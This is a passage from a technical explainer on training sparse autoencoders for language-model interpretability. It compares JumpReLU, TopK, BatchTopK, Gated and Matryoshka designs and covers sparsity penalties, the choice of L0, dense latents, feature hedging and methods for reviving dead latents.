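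$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{d\theta} = (\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the probability density of the encoder's output at the threshold. Each token that drops below the threshold adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error and saves $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\theta = 0.4$, the bracket is $0.16 - 0.25 = -0.09$, so a higher threshold lowers the loss. The derivative reaches zero at $\theta = 0.5$, the cut-off from the direct calculation. With many latents, the formula has $2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$ in place of $\theta^2$, averaged over tokens at the threshold. This accounts for what the other active latents already contribute.

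Training has to estimate this derivative from a batch, but ordinary automatic differentiation returns zero. A straight-through estimator substitutes an invented derivative for the true one when computing gradients, without changing the SAE's output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the infinitely narrow spike in the step's derivative with a rectangle of width $\varepsilon$ and height $1/\varepsilon$, centred on the threshold.

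For each latent, training finds the tokens whose encoder output lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. For each of these tokens, it calculates how much squared error removing the latent would add and subtracts $\lambda$. It then adds up the results and divides by the batch size times $\varepsilon$. This is kernel density estimation, which statisticians use to estimate a probability density from a sample, so the invented derivatives estimate the real gradient of the average loss.

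A small width $\varepsilon$ gives a noisy estimate because few tokens fall inside the window, while a large width brings in tokens too far from the threshold to be informative. The team used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ on activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, with 4,096 tokens per batch. Few activations in any one batch fall inside this window, but the noise averages out over many small updates.

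In this version, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder vectors are trained only on the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE. An activation far above its threshold therefore creates no pressure towards sparsity.

### Smooth penalties that flatten out

Another approach changes the shape of an ordinary penalty so that large activations are penalized little more than small ones. In February 2024, Anthropic reported experiments with the penalty $(A/B)\tanh(Bz)$. Close to zero it rises with slope $A$, like an L1 penalty, and for larger activations it levels off at $A/B$. Its gradient therefore still pushes barely active latents towards zero but has almost no effect on strongly active ones.

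*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-annealing, which replaces the L1 sum with $\lambda \sum_i z_i^p$. Training starts at $p = 1$, which gives the L1 penalty, and lowers $p$ to 0.2, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. Starting with a low $p$ made training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The method also readjusts $\lambda$ as $p$ falls to keep the overall strength of the penalty from changing too much.

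The table compares the penalties at three activation sizes. With the coefficients used there, the last three penalties are about equal at an activation of 1.

| Penalty | Cost at 0.1 | Cost at 1 | Cost at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| L0, λ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tanh, A = 1, B = 4 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $z^{0.2}$, λ = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on the residual streams of small models trained on chess and Othello games, where the board state provides known features. It performed about as well as Gated SAEs and needed less compute. Board games have far fewer kinds of features than natural language, so the result may not fully apply to models trained on natural language.

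### Reconstruction at the same L0

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents to recover the same share of the model's loss. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per training step, so the team gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents reconstructed the residual stream better than L1 SAEs at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. The advantage over L1 grew with the number of latents.

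The JumpReLU comparison used SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, each trained on 8 billion tokens. On the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's cross-entropy loss less than Gated SAEs with the same L0, and matched or slightly outperformed TopK SAEs. The paper calls JumpReLU a mild improvement over earlier methods, partly because it needs neither a second reconstruction loss nor a search for the largest activations.

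Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. With 32 active latents on average, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK and did less harm to the model's predictions. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but did less harm to predictions only at the sparsest level, $k = 16$.

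In their JumpReLU comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained for 1 billion tokens, an eighth as many as in the JumpReLU comparison on Gemma 2 9B. Users of the original JumpReLU method have reported that L0 may hardly change for the first billion tokens. Some of BatchTopK's advantage may therefore come from faster training, and that advantage could shrink in a longer run. The JumpReLU SAEs also matched the target L0 only approximately.

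Better reconstruction did not make typical latents noticeably harder to interpret. In a blind study of Gated and L1 SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored latents from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but this difference could be due to chance. Human raters in the later study gave similar scores to latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

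### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

BatchTopK has become a common default. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* (January 2025) recommends starting with it among the eight types of SAE in the open-source dictionary_learning library, and estimates that six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each could train on 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B for about $1.20. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes BatchTopK with a single threshold after training. P-annealing is now used mainly in combination with other methods or as a baseline. In *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, about 27% of latents were dead in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with p-annealing alone.

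JumpReLU remains in use, but not always with its original loss. In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe that combines JumpReLU thresholds with a tanh penalty:

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4\, z_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2\big).$$

This penalty reaches 96% of its maximum at an activation of 0.5, measured as the length of the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction. With activations scaled as in the April 2024 recipe, most activations large enough to matter receive nearly the same penalty, so it is in effect a smoothed L0 penalty. A second, much smaller penalty applies to latents that don't fire, to prevent them from dying.

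Anthropic also lets the sparsity penalty train all the SAE's parameters, whereas the original method uses it to train only the thresholds. Anthropic's window around each threshold is 2 wide, compared with about 0.05 for the original method when converted to the same scale for Gemma 2 2B, so more tokens contribute to each threshold update.

A researcher outside Anthropic later tested the recipe on artificial data and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. L0 responded to the penalty coefficient without the long delay of the original method, and the SAEs also trained successfully on artificial data, where he had never got the original method to work. At high L0, the SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at detecting known concepts from a few latents. One possible reason is that each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while a BatchTopK SAE uses one for all of them. The test doesn't show which of Anthropic's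 changes made the difference, and Anthropic had not tested them separately either.

### More latents that fire on over 10% of tokens

In the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also measured how often each latent fired over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these dense latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. Very sparse SAEs had almost none.

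Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on at least 10% of tokens. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, that is at most 78. But 78 such latents would account for an average of at least 7.8 active latents per token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

Which SAEs have more dense latents depends on the density threshold. Gated SAEs had about as many latents with a density above 1% as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 70, the density histograms for TopK and JumpReLU had a small, separate peak of very frequent latents. Gated SAEs lacked that peak, but only they had a bulge of latents with densities between 1% and 10%. Perhaps several moderately frequent latents in a Gated SAE together carry the information that one dense latent carries in a JumpReLU SAE, but the histograms alone can't establish this.

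Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the very frequent latents tend to be less interpretable, and that they become more interpretable in sparser SAEs. They also find that the three designs have equally interpretable latents. These findings are compatible because human raters looked at only 405 randomly chosen latents, 135 per design. If fewer than 0.06% of latents are very frequent, a sample of that size will usually contain none.

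In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic had made a similar comparison that also included a standard L1 SAE. They presented it as preliminary work and used lower density cut-offs.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with $k = 20$ had four times as many latents active more than 1% of the time as the L1 SAE, even though its L0 was about half as high. Cunningham and Conerly conclude that both TopK and Gated SAEs have more dense latents than L1 SAEs. For Gated SAEs, their figures support this only at the 0.1% cut-off, because the Gated SAE had fewer latents above 1% than the L1 SAE.

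They also examined the densest latents by hand. In a TopK SAE with $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten, and most had no clear interpretation. In a much sparser SAE, with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents, the densest latents did not seem to be a problem. Since TopK SAEs can reconstruct activations well at a low L0, they recommended using sparser SAEs rather than abandoning TopK.

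That conclusion also led them to reconsider the tanh penalty. In Anthropic's February 2024 experiments with SAEs on MLP activations, tanh gave a better trade-off than L1 between L0 and loss recovered, but the latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to an increase in frequently active latents, some active on over 10% of tokens, and set the method aside. Cunningham and Conerly suggested that these latents might have been less of a problem in a wide, very sparse SAE.

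### Can the price of an activation explain dense latents?

A natural explanation is that L0-style methods penalize dense latents only lightly. Suppose a latent fires with activation 5 on half of all tokens. With the coefficients used above, it adds an average of 2.25 per token to an L1 penalty, after shrinkage, but only 0.125 to an L0 penalty. If this explanation is right, an L1 penalty suppresses latents that fire both often and strongly, while a fixed penalty per activation lets them survive.

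But large activations also reduce the reconstruction error more. Leaving an input of size 5 out of the reconstruction adds 25 to the squared error, far more than either penalty. In the one-latent calculation, both penalties make the latent fire on every input above 0.5. The larger L1 penalty on strong activations therefore gives no reason, by itself, for a strong, frequent latent to disappear.

The decoder bias makes some difference, because it can stand in for a frequent latent at no cost. Suppose a feature has size $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is absent from the rest. Without a latent, the bias settles at $pa$ and leaves an average squared error of $p(1-p)a^2$. A latent removes this error for an average L0 penalty of $p\lambda$, so it is worthwhile when

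$$a > \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{1-p}} .$$

Under L1, the corresponding condition is $a > \lambda / (2(1-p))$, which follows from the shrinkage formula for frequent latents. With the same coefficients as before, both cut-offs are close to 0.5 for rare features. For a feature present on half of all tokens, the cut-off is 0.71 under L0 and 1 under L1. For a feature present on 10% of tokens, it is 0.53 under L0 and 0.56 under L1. The difference between the penalties can therefore account for some very dense latents of moderate strength, but it predicts hardly any difference near the 10% threshold.

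The penalties may also differ in how they act during training. An L1 penalty pushes every nonzero activation down by the same amount, regardless of its size. In the original JumpReLU method, only tokens close to the threshold contribute to the penalty's gradient. A TopK SAE has no such gradient, and a latent with large activations easily stays among the top $k$. Sparsity training with JumpReLU or TopK therefore has little effect on a dense latent once its activations are large.

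Gated SAEs have almost no shrinkage, yet they lack the peak of very dense latents. This counts against Cunningham and Conerly's suggestion that dense latents are a common result of reducing shrinkage. Gated SAEs differ in that the L1 penalty still governs which latents fire, which is some evidence that the penalty helps prevent very dense latents. But Gated SAEs also have a second reconstruction loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

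Anthropic's tanh experiments are evidence against the idea that dense latents survive because too little gradient pushes their activations down. If that were the cause, a strong enough tanh penalty should eliminate them, but they remained when Anthropic raised the penalty. This evidence is limited because the tanh curve is flat for large activations, and multiplying a slope of almost zero by 100 still gives almost zero. However, Anthropic also varied $B$, which determines where the curve flattens, and found no setting that solved the problem. Anthropic said it had no solid theoretical understanding of the link between the tanh penalty and dense latents.

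The JumpReLU team ran a direct test by training JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in place of L0 and leaving everything else unchanged. Reconstruction was worse at a given L0, but the team did not check what happened to the dense latents. One team member guessed that the L1 penalty would eliminate them, because a Gated SAE is roughly a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 loss.

Removing dense latents might also make reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a modified loss could reduce their number, but thought it plausible that Gated SAEs already reconstruct about as well as an SAE can without dense latents. In that case, JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs would depend on its dense latents. They would then carry information about the residual stream that sparser latents can't represent as efficiently.

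## How does the chosen sparsity level change what is learned?

When an SAE's L0 (the number of latents active per token) is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features into the latents it does activate, because this gives a lower reconstruction error than leaving out the weakest features. An SAE with too few latents in total does the same. L0 and width therefore affect what the latents represent, as well as how accurately they reconstruct the activation.

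Most papers treat L0 as a free choice between describing each token with fewer latents and describing it more accurately, because the usual plots of reconstruction error against L0 don't show that any value is wrong. Researchers expected a very high L0 to defeat the purpose of an SAE, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 may be even worse.

### Five features and a budget of 1.8

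They tested this on artificial data with five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features present in an input, is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. A second SAE had an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK applies its budget to a whole batch. This SAE started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for features two through five each gained a positive component of feature one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, those latents gained a negative component instead.

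Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together. This alone could give a latent for French poetry a negative "Harry Potter" component.

### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of two orthogonal features of size 1, but can activate only one latent per token. If each latent matches its own feature, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present. Now suppose the first latent instead contains the first and second features in a ratio of 3 to 2. The numbers follow an example in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof.

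| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct latents | Squared error, first latent mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Second only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Although the mixed latent is wrong every time it fires, it reduces the average error by more than half. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, more generally, that if some inputs contain more than $k$ features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error for TopK SAEs that have no biases and use the same vectors for encoding and decoding.

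When L0 is too low, an SAE with incorrect features can reconstruct its input better than one with the true features. In a larger experiment, the data had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that used the true features had an error of 4.88. If someone found the correct dictionary for a language model, a standard plot of error against L0 could rank it below an incorrect one.

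This weakens comparisons of SAE designs at equal L0. Some of the advantage of TopK or JumpReLU SAEs over L1 SAEs could come from mixing features more effectively. *SynthSAEBench* shows that good reconstruction can occur with poor latents. On its artificial data with 16,384 known features, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, explained the most variance but were poor at recovering the true features.

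### When L0 is too high

With an L0 of 18 on the same 50-feature data, the SAE also learned mixed latents, but many others were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for the most common features. The errors at high L0 probably occur because an SAE with spare active latents can combine several latents to represent one feature, so many different dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well.

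An SAE also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, and the SAE learned the correct features. They started another at 2 and raised it to 11, but many of its latents stayed wrong. It is therefore safer to start training with an L0 that is too high and lower it.

### A diagnostic based on the decoder

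If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their decoder vectors become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right| ,$$

where $n$ is the SAE's width and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$. To choose an L0, a researcher trains several SAEs at different values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. On the 50-feature data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11.

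Suppose two latents track orthogonal features, but each latent's decoder vector also has a component of 0.2 along a third feature. The two decoder vectors then have a cosine similarity of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so this kind of mixing is detectable if enough latents share it.

The argument assumes the true features are nearly orthogonal. In a language model, related features may have overlapping directions, which would raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ even in a correct dictionary. Absorption also makes decoder vectors overlap, because it adds a general feature's direction to more specific latents.

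### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values.

They checked the diagnostic with sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks. A sparse probe predicts a labelled concept from a few latents, so it works best when individual latents track the concept closely. Probe performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the values at which $c_{\text{dec}}$ started to rise.

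At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs were also much better at probing when L0 was high, as in the earlier test of Anthropic's recipe.

They also looked up the L0 of public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents. Most had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low because they estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. That estimate comes from one layer of one model, so it is weak evidence about SAEs trained on other models. The probing tasks also cover only labelled concepts, and the best L0 might be different for other concepts.

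### Feature hedging

A low L0 limits how many latents can be active at once, while a narrow SAE has fewer latents available to represent features. This shortage of latents leads narrow SAEs to mix correlated features, an effect called feature hedging that Chanin and colleagues traced to the reconstruction loss.

They studied the simplest case, an SAE with one latent and two features of size 1. If the latent fires with size 1 whenever feature 1 is present, and the decoder bias adjusts freely, the error is lowest when the latent's decoder vector contains feature 2 with weight

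$$\varepsilon = P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1) .$$

The bias represents how often feature 2 occurs without feature 1, and the latent adds the difference. The formula matches the direction of mixing in all four experiments.

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | ε | Feature 2 in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
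| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

The same reasoning probably explains the negative components in the low-L0 experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof can't account for them because it omits the decoder bias. Without that bias, any two features that sometimes occur together push towards positive mixing, even if they are negatively correlated overall.

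A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging only for positively correlated features. In that case, a latent that includes some of feature 2 can also fire when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. When feature 2 never occurs alone, or when the mixing is negative, the latent doesn't fire any more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage hedging.

Hedging can look like absorption, because both mix features that occur together, but they have different causes and call for opposite changes in width.

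| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Features involved | Any correlated pair | One feature implies the other |
| Which features have latents | Only one | Both |
| Effect on the general latent | Gains some of the other feature in encoder and decoder | Stops firing when the specific feature is present |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | Narrower | Wider |

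To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues take a trained SAE, add 64 latents to one copy, and continue training both copies on the same tokens. If the old latents contained parts of features that now have their own latents, they should lose those parts. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between the two copies in latent $i$'s decoder vector. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i \rVert \Big),$$

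where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new decoder vectors and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The second term corrects for overlap that would occur by chance.

For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was highest at widths of 4,096 latents and below. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536. In a separate test, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

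L0 affected the hedging degree much less than width did. This seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*, but the hedging degree only detects mixing that extra latents can remove. If the mixing comes from too few latents being active per token, adding latents to the dictionary may not remove it. The tested L0 values also ranged only from about 5 to 200, nearly all below the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend.

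### Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design that discourages absorption. The first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, and training applies this requirement at several values of $m$ at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

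where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the standard version, every weight $\beta_m$ is 1. The formula leaves out the sparsity penalty, which BatchTopK versions don't need, and any extra term to prevent dead latents.

Suppose a "starts with S" latent is among the first 128 and a "short" latent comes much later. If the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short", the first 128 latents reconstruct that token badly, so absorption raises the loss. But those 128 latents are in effect a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge, so the "starts with S" latent may gain some of the "short" direction.

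Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights $\beta_m$ to make the two effects cancel. On artificial data with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common.

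On Gemma 2 2B, the team used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step to a smaller level. A factor of about 0.75 did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of how well latents separate concepts. Larger factors did better on a closely related test, and the team could not explain the disagreement.

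In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, despite explaining relatively little variance. Hedging still affects their latents, and according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nothing in the design ensures that an SAE will learn the same useful latents in a different training run or at a different L0.

### Does a low L0 remove dense latents or hide them?

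Neither *Sparse but Wrong* nor the hedging paper counted dense latents at different values of L0. The earlier comparisons of SAE designs found almost no dense latents in very sparse SAEs, but they covered L0 values only up to about 100. The maximum possible number of latents with a density above 0.1 is four times as high at an L0 of 200 as at an L0 of 50, but how many an SAE would learn is unknown.

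Cunningham and Conerly advise training sparser SAEs to avoid dense latents, but this could hide a dense feature. If a language model has a feature present on half of all tokens, an SAE that allows few active latents per token could drop the latent for that feature and spread the feature across many other latents. The density histogram would then show no dense latent, even though the dictionary still contained the feature.

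The 50-feature experiment gives some support to this possibility, since a low L0 did the most damage to the latents for common features. In their theoretical argument for $c_{\text{dec}}$, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also consider a frequent feature that mixes into several other latents. To test the idea in a language model, researchers could measure how much of one dense latent's direction appears in the other latents of sparser SAEs.

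### Is there a correct L0 in a real model?

In the artificial data, the correct L0 is the average number of features present. A language model may not have a single correct L0. In Leask and colleagues' example, the number depends on whether "blue square" counts as one feature or two.

The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* also exaggerate how often features compete for the limited number of active latents. The average feature is present in 22% of inputs in the 50-feature data, whereas the average latent in an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 200 fires on 0.6% of tokens.

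*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a real model, with an average of 34 out of 16,384 features present at a time. Its SAEs have 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own. An L0 of 25 worked well for most designs, which suggests that the best L0 depends on which features have latents as well as how many are present. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but fire more often when those features were absent. No L0 solved both problems, and the best SAE reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes on the same data.

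A single average L0 also has to suit every latent and every token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from Gemma 2 2B onto the decoder vectors of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750. Most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but some formed a separate group with very large values. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. *SoftSAE* (2026) predicts how many latents each input needs, but the researcher still has to choose the average.

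The evidence for a minimum L0 is stronger than the evidence for a single correct value. In the SAEs tested on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, an L0 well below 200 made decoder vectors more alike and probes less accurate. Above that level, some $c_{\text{dec}}$ curves are almost flat, and they match the probing results less closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the diagnostic more reliable for ruling out a bad L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the best one.

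## Why do some latents stop firing, and how are they kept alive?

A latent that is inactive on every token receives no gradient, so training can't easily bring it back. More latents die when an SAE is wider or has a lower L0. Researchers prevent most of these deaths by initializing each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction and by adding a loss that trains dead latents on the SAE's reconstruction error.

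### How many latents die?

In 2024 experiments on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in SAEs with 2 million latents when they took no such measures. They took the 10-million-token definition of a dead latent from Anthropic. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, also from 2024, had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive and about 65% were dead.

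The share of dead latents also varies between layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and defined dead latents the same way.

| Layer | Dead at L0 = 32, width 16,384 | Dead at L0 = 32, width 65,536 | Dead at L0 = 128, width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6% | 17.1% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 27.0% | 61.3% | 0.4% |
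| 23 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At an L0 of 32 and a width of 65,536, each latent would fire about 4,900 times in 10 million tokens if all of them fired equally often. That would be enough to keep every latent alive, but at layer 15 fewer than 40% of the latents fire at all.

### Why an inactive latent stays inactive

Let $\pi_i$ be the encoder's output for latent $i$ before the ReLU, and suppose the decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1. For the L1 loss on one token, the derivative is

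$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } \pi_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

The gradients for the latent's encoder vector and encoder bias are multiples of this derivative, so they are zero whenever the latent is inactive. The decoder vector's gradient is also zero then, because it is proportional to the latent's activation. If $\pi_i$ is negative on every token, none of the latent's own parameters change. Only the decoder bias, which all latents share, can still shift $\pi_i$.

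In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die by never ranking among the $k$ largest on any token, because it then gets no gradient even if its $\pi_i$ is positive. It can recover when the active latents weaken enough for it to enter the top $k$.

### What pushes latents into this state?

When a latent fires under an L1 penalty, training raises its activation only if the SAE error has a component of more than $\lambda/2$ along its decoder vector. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a latent's decoder vector points in a poor direction, so this component averages only 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the activation then averages $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so training lowers the activation on average. The latent fires on fewer and fewer tokens until it stops firing entirely, and then it gets no gradient to raise its activation again.

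Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this effect in ReLU SAEs on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5. The SAEs started with no dead latents, but about 80% of the latents died during training with the strongest of four L1 penalties.

Large optimiser steps can also make a latent that fires occasionally stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues noticed, without testing it systematically, that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents. Simon and colleagues also name high learning rates as a cause. However, when they subtracted the mean from artificial data, fewer than 6% of latents were dead at every learning rate tested across a hundredfold range.

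The Adam optimiser makes large steps more likely for latents that rarely fire. It sets the size of each parameter's step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When a latent doesn't fire for a long time, both averages fade towards zero. With the usual settings, a single firing then moves the latent's parameters by about three times the learning rate on the first step, and by about 32 times the learning rate in total as the averages fade again. A latent with a steady gradient would need about 32 steps to move that far.

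Wang and colleagues call this problem stale momentum and address it with SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that updates a latent's parameters and running averages only when the latent has fired.

### Resampling dead latents

Bricken and colleagues restart dead latents several times during training. They measure the SAE's loss on a large sample of inputs. For each dead latent, they then draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to its squared loss, so badly reconstructed inputs are more likely to be chosen.

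The latent's new decoder vector points in the direction of that input. Its encoder vector points the same way but has a fifth of the average length for live latents, which keeps the new latent from disrupting the others. Its encoder bias returns to zero, and the optimiser's running averages restart. The latent can now fire on similar inputs, which the existing dictionary handles poorly.

Gao and colleagues trained L1 and Gated SAEs on GPT-2 Small to compare them with TopK SAEs, and resampled dead latents four times during training. The L1 and Gated SAEs generally had few dead latents, about as many as the TopK SAEs or fewer.

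### Ghost gradients

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton introduced ghost gradients on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. The SAE makes a second pass that uses only the dead latents and replaces their ReLU with an exponential. An extra loss then trains these latents to reconstruct the SAE error.

The exponential is always positive, so even a latent with a negative encoder output receives a gradient. But the gradient shrinks quickly as the output becomes more negative, because the exponential's slope falls from 0.90 at an output of −0.1 to 0.00005 at −10. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why ghost gradients helped with some deaths caused by the L1 penalty but not with latents whose outputs were far below zero from the start.

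*A note on ghost grads* describes several implementations of the method as confused, so results from different codebases may not be comparable.

### Starting the encoder and decoder in the same direction

If a latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out unrelated, the latent detects one direction and adds a nearly unrelated one to the reconstruction, because two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. This makes the reconstruction worse, so training lowers the latent's activation even without an L1 penalty, and the latent may die before its decoder vector becomes useful.

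Initialising the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix avoids this problem and still lets the two diverge during training. Gao and colleagues found that this initialisation substantially lowered reconstruction error, and that most of the reduction in dead latents came from combining it with their auxiliary loss.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses the same initialisation and raises the L1 coefficient from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, and neither resampling nor ghost gradients lowered the loss further. The team reported no problems at widths up to a few million latents. It is unclear how much the gradual increase in the L1 coefficient contributed.

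### OpenAI's auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues train dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. For each token, they take the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs and use them to approximate the SAE error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

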